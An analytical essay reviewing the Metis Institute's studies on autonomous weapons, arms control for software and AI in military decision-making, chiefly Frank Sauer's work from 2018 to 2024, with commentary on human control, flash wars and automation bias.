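# The Metis Institute's studies on military AI and autonomous weapons

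## 2018: the institute and its first study, on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can pick out a target and attack it without further human involvement. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Progress in robotics and image recognition has since raised the prospect of mobile weapons that search for targets themselves, and governments have been debating at the United Nations in Geneva whether to restrict them. In Germany, the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight regularly advises on the question. It is a research group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich (the Bundeswehr is the German armed forces).

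The Metis Institute combines academic research with advice to the Policy Department of the German defence ministry. It dates from 2018 or shortly before. Its first study came out in February 2018, and Konstantinos Tsetsos has been its head of foresight since that year, according to the Metis Institute's *Dr. Konstantinos Tsetsos*. The director is Carlo Masala, who has held the university's chair of international politics since July 2007. Before that he worked at the NATO Defense College in Rome, where he rose to deputy director of the research department, according to the Bundesbank's *Prof. Dr. Carlo Masala* (2024).

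Metis Studies are short; the first has four pages of text. The authors write for practitioners, draw on scholarly literature, press reports and interviews with experts, and give their own views, not those of the ministry, the Bundeswehr or the university. The studies leave out references, so readers have to email to ask for the source of a claim. This keeps the studies readable, but when an argument relies on what "experts" believe, readers can't tell from the text which experts, or how many.

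Frank Sauer, the institute's head of research, wrote the first study and is the institute's main author on weapons technology. He is a political scientist who had earlier written a book on why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. By 2018 he had already taken a side on autonomous weapons. His *List of Publications* includes a 2016 article whose subtitle declares that now is the time to ban them. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frank Sauer*, he is also a leading member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the founding groups of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2018 he served on a task force of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens. He and four co-authors argued in the foundation's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018) that people must keep control over weapons and the use of force.

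Sauer also advises the developers of the Future Combat Air System, a European programme for a new generation of combat aircraft, as a member of its expert commission on the responsible use of technology. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up the commission, starting in 2019, to propose ethical and legal guard rails for the programme. The FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* lists Airbus's head of the programme among the members. The 2018 study already shows something of this double position, since Sauer asks for an international ban but also advises the Bundeswehr to use as much autonomy as such a ban would allow.

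### Which weapons count as autonomous

In the Metis Institute's *The security-policy effects of digitisation* (2018), Sauer mostly avoids the term "artificial intelligence". He thinks the word "intelligence" is misleading because the machine learning of the day was powerful at finding patterns, but only within narrow tasks. In an interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Christian Democrats, he described the technology that worried him as "relatively speaking, quite 'dumb'".

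Sauer defines autonomy by which functions a weapon performs without a person, whatever software it runs on. He takes this approach from the US military's directive on autonomous weapons and from the Red Cross, and applies it to the **targeting cycle**, the sequence of steps in an attack: find, fix, track, select, engage, assess. For example, a crew hunting for an enemy artillery gun finds something that might be a gun, fixes its position and tracks it if it moves. The crew then selects it as the target, engages it (fires) and assesses whether they hit it. Selecting and engaging are the **critical functions**, because in these steps someone decides to use force against a particular target and then does so. He considers a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can go through all six steps with its own sensors and software and without human control or supervision.

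By this test, autonomous weapons have long existed. Patriot, the American air-defence system, can engage targets without human intervention when time is too short for a person to react. But such systems usually stay in one place, repeat the same pre-programmed actions and fire at incoming munitions. Sauer is concerned with weapons that move through open and changing surroundings for long periods. His example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy air-defence radar, then attacks the radar. Its task is narrow, but no person chooses which radar it hits or when.

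Sauer calls it misleading to argue that autonomous weapons are nothing new because homing missiles also steer themselves to their targets. Whoever fires a missile has already chosen a target, but a commander can give an autonomous weapon a "mission" and leave it to select targets later, perhaps much later. He suggests that this is the reason to develop such weapons.

Sauer thinks the Bundeswehr should preserve **meaningful human control**. The phrase means that people must understand how a weapon works, be able to intervene in what it does, and be able to answer for its effects, though Sauer uses it without defining it. The German original, the Metis Institute's *Sicherheitspolitische Auswirkungen der Digitalisierung* (2018), uses *menschliche Verfügungsgewalt*, roughly "human power of disposal", which has no equivalent of "meaningful". The German term echoes the coalition agreement of the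 German government of the time, which rejected autonomous weapons removed from human *Verfügung* and called for outlawing them worldwide. A politician could endorse either wording without saying how much a person must know or do for the control to count.

### What armies gain

Sauer lists three military advantages under discussion, beyond the general one that machines can take over dull and dangerous work.

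One soldier could direct many autonomous weapons, or a whole swarm, while today's remotely controlled aircraft need people to fly them. Autonomous weapons could also do without a radio link. An enemy can jam or hijack a link, and the signal may give away the weapon's position. A link also always adds a delay between the operator's command and the machine's response. A weapon that does not need one is faster and can work where no signal gets through.

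The remaining claim is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, because they would combine up-to-the-second reconnaissance with quick decisions and precise fire. Sauer reports this claim without endorsing it, and writes that lawyers and roboticists dispute it fiercely. He then turns to the objections.

### The legal and ethical objections

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Sauer says flatly that a machine could not do this in 2018. Telling a combatant from a civilian requires understanding context and social meaning, and even people often find it extremely hard. He adds that image-recognition systems are easy to fool. Researchers were already studying "adversarial examples", inputs altered so that a system misreads them. An enemy could feed a weapon manipulated images or,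 if the weapon learns while in use, deceive it repeatedly until it learns the wrong lesson.

Sauer also discusses who is accountable for an unlawful killing. Lawyers broadly agree on who is responsible when a soldier fires a homing missile, but he finds no majority opinion among them on autonomous weapons. Errors will happen through faulty software or hardware, the confusion of battle or enemy interference, and he fears a "responsibility gap" in which no one is legally accountable for a violation.

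His last objection concerns human dignity. International law protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered, and a machine that cannot reliably recognise them will attack people it should spare. Sauer thinks that, beyond individual breaches of law, this conflicts with a general duty not to strip people of their dignity or expose them to needless cruelty, even in war. He concludes that the Bundeswehr should not hand the decision to kill to machines that understand neither ethics nor the difference between life and death.

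### Flash wars and submarines

The strategic part of the study argues that a force that can act before its opponent has finished deciding has a large advantage. Each side therefore has reason to take slow humans out of the process, and each step by one side pushes the other to follow. Sauer cites Robert Work, who promoted autonomy in the US armed forces as deputy secretary of defence and worried that the race would end with machines making the decision to kill. Sauer also reports a Chinese term, "battlefield singularity", for the point after which fighting moves too fast for humans to understand.

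One danger he sees is a "flash war", similar to a "flash crash" in the stock market. Trading programs react to one another within fractions of a second, and occasionally they set off a crash that none of their designers intended. In May 2010, for instance, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can deal with this because they make the rules and can halt trading, but no one has that authority over opposing armies. If two autonomous systems met and one misread the other, attack and counterattack could follow before anyone could step in.

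The trading analogy shows that machines can each work as designed and still produce a disaster together, which is its most important point. But Sauer gives no case of opposing autonomous weapons escalating by accident. Trades also cost next to nothing and take effect at once, while drones need time to arrive and missiles run out, so many kinds of fighting would have pauses in which a commander could call a halt. The risk seems most serious where weapons are fast, numerous and close together, and where both sides have allowed them to return fire without human approval.

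The other danger is nuclear escalation. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence in its "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Missile submarines provide this because they are hard to find. Sauer writes that the Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship whose development the US military research agency DARPA was funding, limits other countries' second strike because it can detect and follow submerged missile submarines. He connects this with "entanglement", in which conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces or their warning and command systems. The Trump administration had just announced in its nuclear posture review that the United States might answer a significant non-nuclear strategic attack with nuclear weapons, and Russia had long held a similar position. A conventional move against a submarine or a warning system could therefore lead to a nuclear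 response.

Sauer's general reasoning here is sound, but the Sea Hunter was a weak example. It was a single vessel still undergoing tests, and DARPA had conceived it to trail quiet diesel-electric submarines, whereas the submarines that carry the major powers' long-range nuclear missiles are nuclear-powered. A more awkward problem is that the rule Sauer goes on to propose would not stop a navy from using a fleet of such ships to make another country feel that its nuclear force was exposed. Following a submarine means finding, fixing and tracking it, which a navy could do while keeping a person in charge of every decision to fire.

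### What Sauer recommended

That rule is to use autonomy in the noncritical steps of the targeting cycle, such as navigation and target recognition, and to leave selecting and engaging targets to humans.

Sauer asked for a published policy document on autonomy in weapons for the Bundeswehr. The United States and Britain already had one, and the German text also names the Netherlands. The Bundeswehr's document would apply for five years and then be reviewed. It would require meaningful human control over what Sauer calls the "last two phases" of the targeting cycle. In his own list these are engagement and assessment, but he clearly means selection and engagement, and the German text has the same mistake. Readers of a study can work this out, but the same wording in a military regulation, taken literally, would let a machine select the target as long as a person controlled engagement and assessment.

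The wording has a second problem. Sauer says that keeping these two steps under human control means having no "fully autonomous" weapons, but he defines full autonomy as running the entire cycle. Suppose a scout finds and tracks a column of vehicles, then sends a munition that chooses among them and strikes. The munition has performed both critical functions but is not, by his definition, fully autonomous. The version of the rule that names the critical functions is therefore better.

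Sauer offers sample wording for an exception for defensive systems. It would cover systems limited to a small, fixed set of pre-programmed actions, in simple surroundings, under extreme time pressure, in response to incoming fire and against lifeless military objects. Such systems would not set off the kind of flash war he fears, because shooting down a missile is not an attack on whoever launched it. But his conditions are stricter than the everyday idea of "air defence". They exclude aircraft with people in them, such as the British and American aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down by mistake in Iraq in 2003, killing their crews. The English text also limits the exception to "stationary" systems, while the German says *fest installiert*, or permanently mounted, which would include a missile launcher bolted to the deck of a frigate even though the ship moves.

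Sauer also wanted a research programme on how far machines can support a human decision before it is no longer really a human one, with the Future Combat Air System as one example. He recommended that Germany work out confidence-building measures and good practice with its allies, and push harder for a binding international ban on selecting and engaging targets without human control, again with an exception for defensive systems. He wanted the ban to be verifiable and asked for work on verification methods.

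Sauer presents all this under the heading of exploiting advantages and avoiding risks, which understates what an army would give up. Two of the three advantages come largely from taking people out of the critical functions. If a person must approve each target, the weapon needs a working link at the moment of attack, and one soldier can supervise only as many weapons as he or she can follow. An army that kept to the rule while its enemy did not would lose some speed, and under heavy jamming it might be unable to attack. Sauer may well be right that these losses are worth accepting, but the study does not estimate them. He leaves it to the research programme to work out whether a person could exercise control beforehand by setting tight limits on the area, the time and the type of target.

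### Would the objections hold against a perfect machine?

It helps to imagine a weapon that never misidentifies anyone and always weighs civilian harm correctly. Which of Sauer's arguments would be left?

Sauer's objection that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians was, as he says himself, a judgement on the technology of 2018, which has since moved on. Image-recognition systems then typically put a label on an object, while current models can describe what the people in a picture are doing, which is closer to the grasp of context he found missing. His confident "no" therefore needs to be argued again. The answer may still be no, because describing a photograph is much easier than recognising a surrender through smoke while an enemy tries to deceive the camera, and image models can still be fooled on purpose. A fair test would compare a weapon's mistakes with those of soldiers in the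 same conditions. Sauer mentions how hard soldiers find the task but never makes that comparison, and without it neither his objection nor the rival claim that machines would spare civilians can be settled.

The responsibility gap is partly independent of technology, since there is no agreed legal rule for assigning responsibility and better sensors will not supply one. Sauer holds that the gap would be a problem even if the systems made no errors, though he does not explain why. If a weapon never broke the law, there would be no violation for anyone to answer for. The objection is much stronger for real machines, which do fail. States could close the gap by decree and make the commander who launches the weapon liable for whatever it does, but this could mean punishing an officer for something he or she neither intended nor could have foreseen. The Böll task force devoted a chapter of its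 report to the issue, including the "many hands" through which such a weapon passes and the shortcomings of proposed solutions.

Dignity is the hardest to classify, because Sauer combines two arguments. The first is that a machine may fail to recognise a wounded soldier, a problem that better performance could solve. The second is that a machine has no idea what killing is, which would remain true however well it aimed. On this view, it wrongs a person to be killed by a process in which nobody considered whether he or she should die. Critics can answer that nobody considers the individual victims of a shell fired at a map reference either, and that people in a war zone might gladly give up this sort of dignity for a lower chance of being killed. The best available response is Sauer's distinction between a missile and a mission, since a person at least decided to fire the shell at that place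 and time. Whether that is enough to outweigh lives saved is a moral question that tests of image recognition can't settle. Sauer evidently came to put more weight on dignity, since a year later he and Elvira Rosert, now the institute's head of strategy, published an article in which they told campaigners to "put human dignity first".

A flash war could start without any malfunction. Better machines are also faster, and even flawless systems built by rival armies would interact for the first time in a crisis, with neither side knowing how the other's would react. Of the arguments in the 2018 study, this one is the least weakened by technical progress, but it also has the least direct evidence.

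## 2020 to 2022: arms control for software, and drones for the Bundeswehr

In 2018 Sauer had called for a verifiable ban on autonomous weapons but had not said how states could verify it. He took up the problem in *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* (2020), the institute's Study No. 20. He argues that arms control has mostly worked by counting weapons, and that counting is of little use when software determines what a weapon can do.

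### Why counting fails

A state that gives up weapons wants to know that its rivals have done the same. Traditional treaties therefore define a type of weapon, limit or ban it, and let inspectors check the numbers. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that each side could keep. If inspectors found 60 tanks at a base where a state had declared 50, that was a violation. The risk of being caught discouraged cheating.

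By 2020 this system was in poor shape for political reasons. Russia had effectively ended the treaty in 2015, and the Trump administration was planning to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over one another's territory to observe it. Sauer argues that better relations would not be enough to repair the system. An inspector can easily count twenty uncrewed weapons, but cannot tell from the outside whether they can fight as a single swarm, which would give them more military value than twenty separate machines. An inspection also cannot establish that a weapon will always wait for a person's approval before it fires, because this may depend on one click in its user interface, which the owner can undo once the inspector has left.

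Sauer's answer is **qualitative arms control**, which sets rules for how states develop and use weapons and limits the hardware second, if at all. He points out that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons have always had to work without countable units. The biological weapons precedent is not very encouraging, because the convention that bans them has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

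He also wants arms controllers to use new technology themselves. Machine learning can find mines in ground-radar images and recognise components that are subject to export controls, and commercial satellites can photograph any place on Earth up to twice a day. These tools detect objects and activity, but they would not reveal whether a person approved an attack, which is the hardest thing to verify. States could require weapons to keep tamper-proof records of every order to fire, and let inspectors examine them after a disputed attack. The records would help only after the attack, though, and sharing them might show an adversary how the weapon works.

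### Three technologies and their remedies

Sauer tests the idea on three technologies. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, then glides through the upper atmosphere and manoeuvres on the way to its target. He worries that the country under attack cannot tell for some time where the vehicle is heading or whether its warhead is nuclear. A government that assumes the worst may retaliate before it loses its own nuclear weapons. He is not worried about the vehicle's speed, since ballistic missile warheads have always been about as fast. He proposes a moratorium on tests, which other states could easily verify. Failing that, he proposes advance notice of tests, exchanges of flight data and declarations of each vehicle's warhead type. The declarations are the weakest of these measures, because an opponent would have to take them on trust.

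A brain-computer interface reads a person's brain activity and passes it to a machine. It appeals to militaries because people often still recognise threats in confusing scenes better than computers do, but are slow to work the controls. With an interface, a soldier could select and fire a weapon much faster. Sauer fears that the weapon would then respond to something like a reflex, before the soldier had consciously decided anything, and that it would be unclear whether the soldier was responsible. This is the most speculative of his cases, and he names no weapon that works this way, but it shows that having a human in the process does not guarantee human control. He proposes codes of conduct for scientists, independent risk assessments and a "principle of cognitive liberty" against intrusion into people's minds. These would mainly protect the person wearing the interface, and would not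 settle whether a soldier may fire a weapon with it.

Sauer lists four options for autonomous weapons, from most to least demanding. States could add a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they hold the Geneva talks, that makes human control over the use of force a principle of international law. By 2020 the talks had produced only eleven guiding principles, and he thought a protocol unlikely. States could instead agree on a politically binding code of conduct and promise not to delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. A third option is to expand the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires. At a minimum, states could share good practice on keeping people in control, from a weapon's design to its use.

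Sauer expects the code of conduct to need less political will than the protocol, but the code he describes would forbid much the same thing. A government that wants weapons to choose their own targets would have the same reason to reject it, even if a political promise is easier to abandon later. The two lower options are easier because they require less of states. Each state carries out its own Article 36 reviews and need not publish the results, so it could review an autonomous weapon, find it lawful and deploy it.

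### Paul Scharre on what might persuade great powers

In March 2021 Sauer put some of these questions to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The institute published the conversation in Metis Interviews as *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021).

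Scharre worries most about instability between states. He thinks this risk received too little attention because human rights groups and a UN rapporteur put autonomous weapons on the agenda as a humanitarian issue. In what he admits may be a cynical view, countries care about the laws of war roughly as much as they want to, and another treaty will hardly change a government that ignores the existing ones. He suspects that humanitarian appeals would do little to persuade Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping, but that a shared interest in stability might persuade them.

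Sauer shares the worry, as his flash-war argument shows, and Scharre names him among those who had written about it. They differ over which argument to put first, since Sauer and Rosert had advised campaigners in 2019 to lead with human dignity. An appeal to dignity may win over the public and smaller states, which can build pressure for a treaty, but the major military powers can refuse to join. Scharre aims his argument at those powers. However, fear of accidental war gives a government much more reason to keep its autonomous weapons from clashing with a rival's than to keep a person in charge of attacks on insurgents who have none.

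Scharre's suggestion fits the narrower purpose. He would like states to explore "rules of the road" for how autonomous systems behave when they meet. He did not expect the United States or other NATO countries to support a binding treaty, although he had written in his doctoral thesis that all states would be better off without autonomous weapons.

He also cares little whether diplomats call it "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment", and would rather they worked out what it means. He proposes that they imagine robots able to do anything people want, and then ask what part humans should still play in decisions to kill, and why. That way, they don't have to settle what machines will be able to do in ten or twenty years, which experts disagree about.

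Scharre distinguishes between recognising a target and judging whether an attack is justified. A trained person can confirm in a moment that an object is a tank. Weighing the harm to civilians takes longer, but commanders can do part of it beforehand when they set the rules of engagement. He therefore thinks the military benefits of full autonomy are probably overstated. His example is C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Its software filters out false alarms, and a person then checks the target by eye. Scharre's argument is a good answer to the objection that humans are too slow, but not to the problem of jamming.

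Scharre was wary of hype more generally. He had found that weapons were often less autonomous than their makers advertised, and he declined to guess how autonomously the loitering munitions had operated in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. He expected armed groups to mount large autonomous drone attacks within five to ten years, since even a shop-bought drone could have more autonomy than the US Air Force's Reaper. He thought armies would probably hand more decisions to machines gradually, beyond missile defence. Given armies' safety record, he had little confidence that they would do it well, and he feared that people would overestimate what the machines could do.

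### Drones after the invasion of Ukraine

Sauer returned to the subject in June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with *Uncrewed systems* (Metis Study No. 28). Both armies were using cheap commercial quadcopters to find artillery targets, and had loitering munitions such as the American Switchblade and the Russian Lancet-3. The Bundeswehr had long experience with unarmed reconnaissance drones, but its attempts to develop a loitering munition had failed.

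The first of them, Taifun, ended in 2007. According to Sauer, one reason was that it was supposed to detect and attack targets automatically, which was too ambitious for the technology of the time. The second, WaBEP, would have combined a German reconnaissance drone with the Israeli Harop loitering munition, and ended in 2016. Taifun was meant to do what Sauer wanted to restrict in 2018, and the obstacle he mentions was technical rather than ethical. He notes that object recognition had improved a great deal since Taifun ended, so a new project might succeed. If it did, only a rule would stop the Bundeswehr from fielding such a weapon.

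In 2022, after eight years of discussion, Germany also decided to arm the Heron TP, a large Israeli-made drone. A crew on the ground flies the drone and fires its weapons, so the debate settled little about autonomy.

Sauer sets Germany three aims, named in the wordplay of the German title, *Rüstung, Kontrolle und Rüstungskontrolle* (armaments, control and arms control). He argues that the Bundeswehr should use many more uncrewed systems, including loitering munitions, and learn to defend itself against small drones. It should also publish a doctrine on how people keep control of such systems, and Germany should work harder for international rules. Sauer holds that these aims need not conflict, and uses a short story to illustrate this.

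### The story and what it can prove

"In the Drone Forest" describes an exercise in which Major Erkan Güler commands an experimental German unit, with a Finnish colleague, Miika Kangaste. The armed forces' innovation unit has taken apart three intercepted reconnaissance drones and designed plastic dents, 3D-printed overnight, that stop the enemy's image recognition from identifying the armoured vehicle of Güler's unit. Small relay drones settle in the trees and connect his unit by laser, because radio would give away its position. When four-legged robots find the opposing artillery, the command system suggests weapons. Güler checks each target separately before he confirms the attack. Howitzers open fire and six loitering munitions launch 34 seconds later.

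Güler is following a NATO doctrine that resulted from an accident. Four years earlier, near the Senkaku islands in the East China Sea, a software error had led a swarm of US Navy drones to attack uncrewed Chinese patrol boats. The two navies stopped the exchange at the last minute. Three years later, the UN adopted an agreement limiting states' use of autonomy in weapons. The United States and China initiated it, Germany and France did much to broker it, and Russia stayed out.

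Sauer had defended this kind of exercise in Metis Studien's *Science-Fiction und Vorausschau* (2019). He argued that fiction lets planners rehearse possible futures and can help bring a future about by giving people something to work towards. He conceded that science fiction's failed predictions probably far outnumber its successful ones.

The story can show that the three aims are compatible in at least one imaginable world, and it helps identify what that world would need. It can't show that such a world is likely, or that the aims would remain compatible in a worse one. Sauer chose favourable conditions for his major. Güler is on an exercise, his network survives the jamming, and he is far enough ahead of his opponent to look at every target. With sixty targets on the screen and shells landing around the dugout, the same officer might confirm the whole list without reading it.

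In the scenario, an accident frightens two rivals into an agreement, much as Scharre would have expected, and humanitarian concern plays a smaller part. Germany helps to negotiate, but a near-war in Asia makes the talks possible. The country that the Bundeswehr would most plausibly have to fight does not sign, so Güler would have to follow the rules against an enemy that had accepted none of them. Even in a clash that Sauer invented as a warning, people have time to step in, so the danger is milder than in the flash war he described in 2018.

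### A doctrine and two foreign models

Much of the advice in Study No. 28 concerns speed. Sauer wants more experiments under realistic conditions, shorter procurement and more attention to uses that the German drone debate had hardly covered, such as self-driving trucks in supply convoys. He also asks for widely available defences against drones, both jammers and weapons that shoot them down. His 2018 advice included neither point.

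By 2022 he had further reasons for wanting Germany to publish a doctrine. Without one, the country would find it harder to work with allies, develop the Future Combat Air System and influence international standards. He names the United States and France as being ahead, though neither offers quite what he had asked for in 2018.

The American directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing how the military develops, buys, tests and uses autonomous weapons. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. That revision, already under way when Sauer was writing, added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's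 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, and told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision before, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out.

The French model is the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). The committee rejects fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them as weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits people have set, and can act without a commander's assessment of the situation. France had already renounced such weapons, which by the committee's account did not yet exist. The committee accepts lethal weapons that "integrate autonomy", and would let a commander delegate even the engagement of targets to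 them, within limits of area and time. Harpy, an Israeli munition that seeks out and attacks radars, could well qualify as one of these weapons, although Sauer's 2018 rule would have excluded it.

Sauer writes that France adopted the report as national policy. ActuIA reported that the ministry at first promised only to study it, but the committee's distinction is now the French position, according to EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*. In a later opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* (2025), the same committee recommends technology that lets commanders vary the degree of automation with the circumstances. Sauer had warned in 2020 that inspectors cannot see this kind of adjustable setting.

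Germany could therefore copy either country and end up with a published doctrine but little of the restraint he first wanted. His own wording had also become looser. In 2018 he wanted to leave the selection and engagement of targets to people, except in narrowly defined defence. In 2022 he asked for rules on the "responsible" use of autonomy in both functions, relied more on context, and warned against handing life-and-death decisions to machines "unnecessarily". A flexible standard may be more realistic in a war with heavy jamming, but he did not say who should decide what is necessary.

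Sauer is stricter about weapons aimed specifically at people, which he wants the Bundeswehr to reject, following a proposal by the Red Cross. Such a weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a "target profile", a stored description of what to attack. His rule would exclude profiles built on faces, body heat, gait or other human features. A weapon could still look for tanks and kill their crews, but soldiers who climbed out to surrender would not match the profile, and neither would a civilian on foot. The rule would not protect someone driving a lorry that the software mistook for a military one, and it would stop the Bundeswehr from using munitions that hunt infantry autonomously. It is nevertheless the easiest of his proposals to turn into an instruction for engineers, because it restricts what they may program a weapon to look for.

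### Buying drones while trying to restrict them

Sauer is right that a country can buy loitering munitions and campaign for limits on them without contradicting itself. He wants to regulate how armies use such weapons, and an army can own a munition while requiring a person to choose its targets. Armies likewise own artillery and accept laws against shelling civilians. He adds that Germany, which by then had Europe's largest defence budget, could do more to set international standards if it had a clear doctrine.

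The difficulty follows from his 2020 analysis. If one click can make a remotely steered munition autonomous, Russian planners who see the German stockpile cannot verify German restraint and have to prepare for the most dangerous use. German planners have to think the same way about Russia's stockpile. Buying the weapons may therefore deepen the mistrust that stands in the way of an agreement, even if every German officer obeys the doctrine.

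The doctrine would be hard to follow in combat. When jamming cuts the link to a munition that can also attack without one, its commander must abandon the attack or give up human control. An army can avoid this choice by buying only munitions that cannot select targets by themselves, but it will then lose some of them to jamming. Alternatively, it can let a munition continue without the link, but only within a small area, for a few minutes and against one type of vehicle. This option is close to the French position and some way from Sauer's 2018 position.

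Whether the three aims are compatible in practice depends a good deal on which comes first. The Bundeswehr can demand munitions that suit its rules if it settles its doctrine before ordering, but if the weapons arrive first, officials will be tempted to write the rules around them. Sauer asks for all three at once. Germany began buying loitering munitions in 2025.

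## 2024: artificial intelligence in military decisions

Most of the work behind a military attack consists of tasks such as collecting and interpreting reports, comparing plans and writing orders, and software can take over much of it. Sauer and Julian Werner turned to these wider uses in *Artificial intelligence in the armed forces* (2024), Metis Study No. 40. They criticize that people debating military AI with the war in Ukraine in mind often consider only weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

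Sauer and Werner organise the subject around the **OODA loop**, a model of military decisions devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Its four steps are observe, orient, decide and act, and a force that completes them faster can act before its opponent has adjusted. They use the steps to describe an ideal infantry operation by the Bundeswehr's Rapid Response Forces Division.

### An infantry operation in four steps

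In the observe step, drones fly planned reconnaissance routes, and AI combines their recordings with data from radios, helmet cameras, service smartphones and satellites. Soldiers still do the fighting later, and Sauer and Werner expect the fuller picture to help them survive.

In the orient step, AI turns the images into 3D models of streets and buildings, which replace sandboxes and cardboard models. Officers can ask aloud for covered approach routes or landing zones. The software also classifies what the drones have found and ranks it for targeting, so the soldiers who used to process the data can do other work.

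AI can simulate how each plan might unfold and compare the plans against the same constraints and risks, which may show that the commander favours one out of habit. Sauer and Werner leave the decision to the commander, along with intuition, empathy and leadership by example, because people can inspire soldiers in a way that machines cannot.

In the act step, AI drafts and illustrates the order, sends it to subordinate units and helps them break it down into tasks. Soldiers can ask the system for tomorrow's weather or an approach with good cover without going through headquarters. This step need not involve weapons. For example, the Bundeswehr was testing Grille, a drone that can carry up to 700 kg, to fly wounded soldiers out of combat zones.

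The commander makes the final decision in this scenario, but the machine has already influenced it in the orient step. If the software ranks a farmhouse first and a wood fortieth, the commander may never look at the wood. In a table comparing good and bad teamwork, Sauer and Werner have the machine present data in good teamwork and prioritise it in bad teamwork, so their ideal operation includes something they warn against. Some ranking is unavoidable when sensors find more than a staff can examine, so officers would at least need to see what the software ranked low, and why.

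### Two ways to go wrong

Sauer and Werner worry that armies will misunderstand what AI can do. They describe it as good at optimisation and at finding patterns in large amounts of data, which lets it make predictions, filter information and show how complicated things are connected. But war rarely presents routine problems like those in a warehouse, and armed forces often have so little data that they must train AI on artificial examples. Sauer and Werner also distinguish two kinds of reasoning. AI reasons inductively, by generalising from many cases, while people can also reason abductively, by finding the most likely explanation for a few odd clues. For example, a patrol that finds a village deserted on market day may suspect an ambush without having seen many similar cases.

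An army that understands all this can still divide the work badly between people and machines. Leaving too many tasks to people wastes the machine's speed, while handing over too many means losing control. As an example of a good division, Sauer and Werner describe a doctor who uses AI to diagnose skin cancer more reliably, then decides on the treatment herself with the patient.

They illustrate the military version with two creatures from Greek myth. A **centaur** has a human head on a horse's body, and in a centaur team the human directs the machine. Their example is a loitering munition that helps find a military target as part of a sensor network. The munition strikes only after a person who knows the operation and the current situation has examined the target critically and decided to attack. That person bears the legal and ethical responsibility, and the army risks a drone instead of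 a soldier.

In the **minotaur** arrangement, named after the creature with a bull's head on a human body, the machine directs the human. In the study's example, a battle management system generates targets and presents them to an operator in quick succession. Under this pressure, the operator eventually trusts the machine blindly, an extreme case of **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The operator is still formally responsible but no longer really decides anything.

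Sauer and Werner imagine such an operator approving a target every minute, or even every second, without fully grasping the why, what, who, where, when and how of the attack. One approval a minute leaves at most ten seconds for each of these six questions. One a second leaves at most a sixth of a second, which is too short to read the question. If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can examine twelve targets an hour, and a system that produces sixty an hour needs five officers.

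Commanders can answer some of the questions before the first target appears, as Scharre had pointed out in 2021. The rules of engagement may settle the "why", for example. But an officer cannot learn from the rules who is in a particular building now. Extra time also helps little if the officer can consult only the system that proposed the target. To check the proposal, the officer needs another source, such as a live camera or a call to a nearby unit.

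### Control without remote control

Sauer had used the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2018. He and Werner now set out three conditions for it: understanding, intervention and responsibility. They say people must understand a machine well enough to predict its effects, and they treat responsibility as the result of the other two conditions.

An operator could control a munition without steering it, by sending it to look for tanks in one valley for ten minutes, knowing how it recognises a tank and being able to call it off. A person can also be closely involved and still lack control. As CNAS (2026), Scharre's think tank, points out, operators were "in the loop" when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but they did not understand what the system was doing, partly because of automation. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive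 Offloading* warns that merely requiring a person in front of the machine creates a false sense of security.

Intervention is the hardest condition to meet in combat, because it requires a working communications link. Sauer and Werner report that a software update lets the Russian Lancet munition select and engage targets automatically, so jamming can't stop its final approach. They assert that NATO forces would never have considered such a system acceptable, and probably not similar Ukrainian software either. That claim is too confident, because France's defence ethics committee had accepted such delegation, within limits, in 2021.

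### Will minotaurs win?

Scharre introduced the military centaur in a 2016 article, and the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke replied with the minotaur in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). Sauer and Werner base their table on both texts but use the minotaur only as a warning. They don't mention that Sparrow and Henschke expect it to defeat the centaur in important kinds of warfare. Robert Sparrow is not an enthusiast for autonomous weapons. He helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Sauer belongs.

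Sparrow and Henschke note that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already identify and rank targets, but robots struggle to cross mud, load a howitzer or clear a building, so officers are easier to replace than gunners. Similarly, algorithms in Amazon's warehouses decide what workers fetch. As fighting speeds up, people have less time to decide, which gives armies more reason to let machines do it. Automation bias also shifts decisions to machines, because soldiers will come to treat advice from a usually reliable system as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this may already be true of C-RAM, the rocket defence system that Scharre presents as a model centaur.

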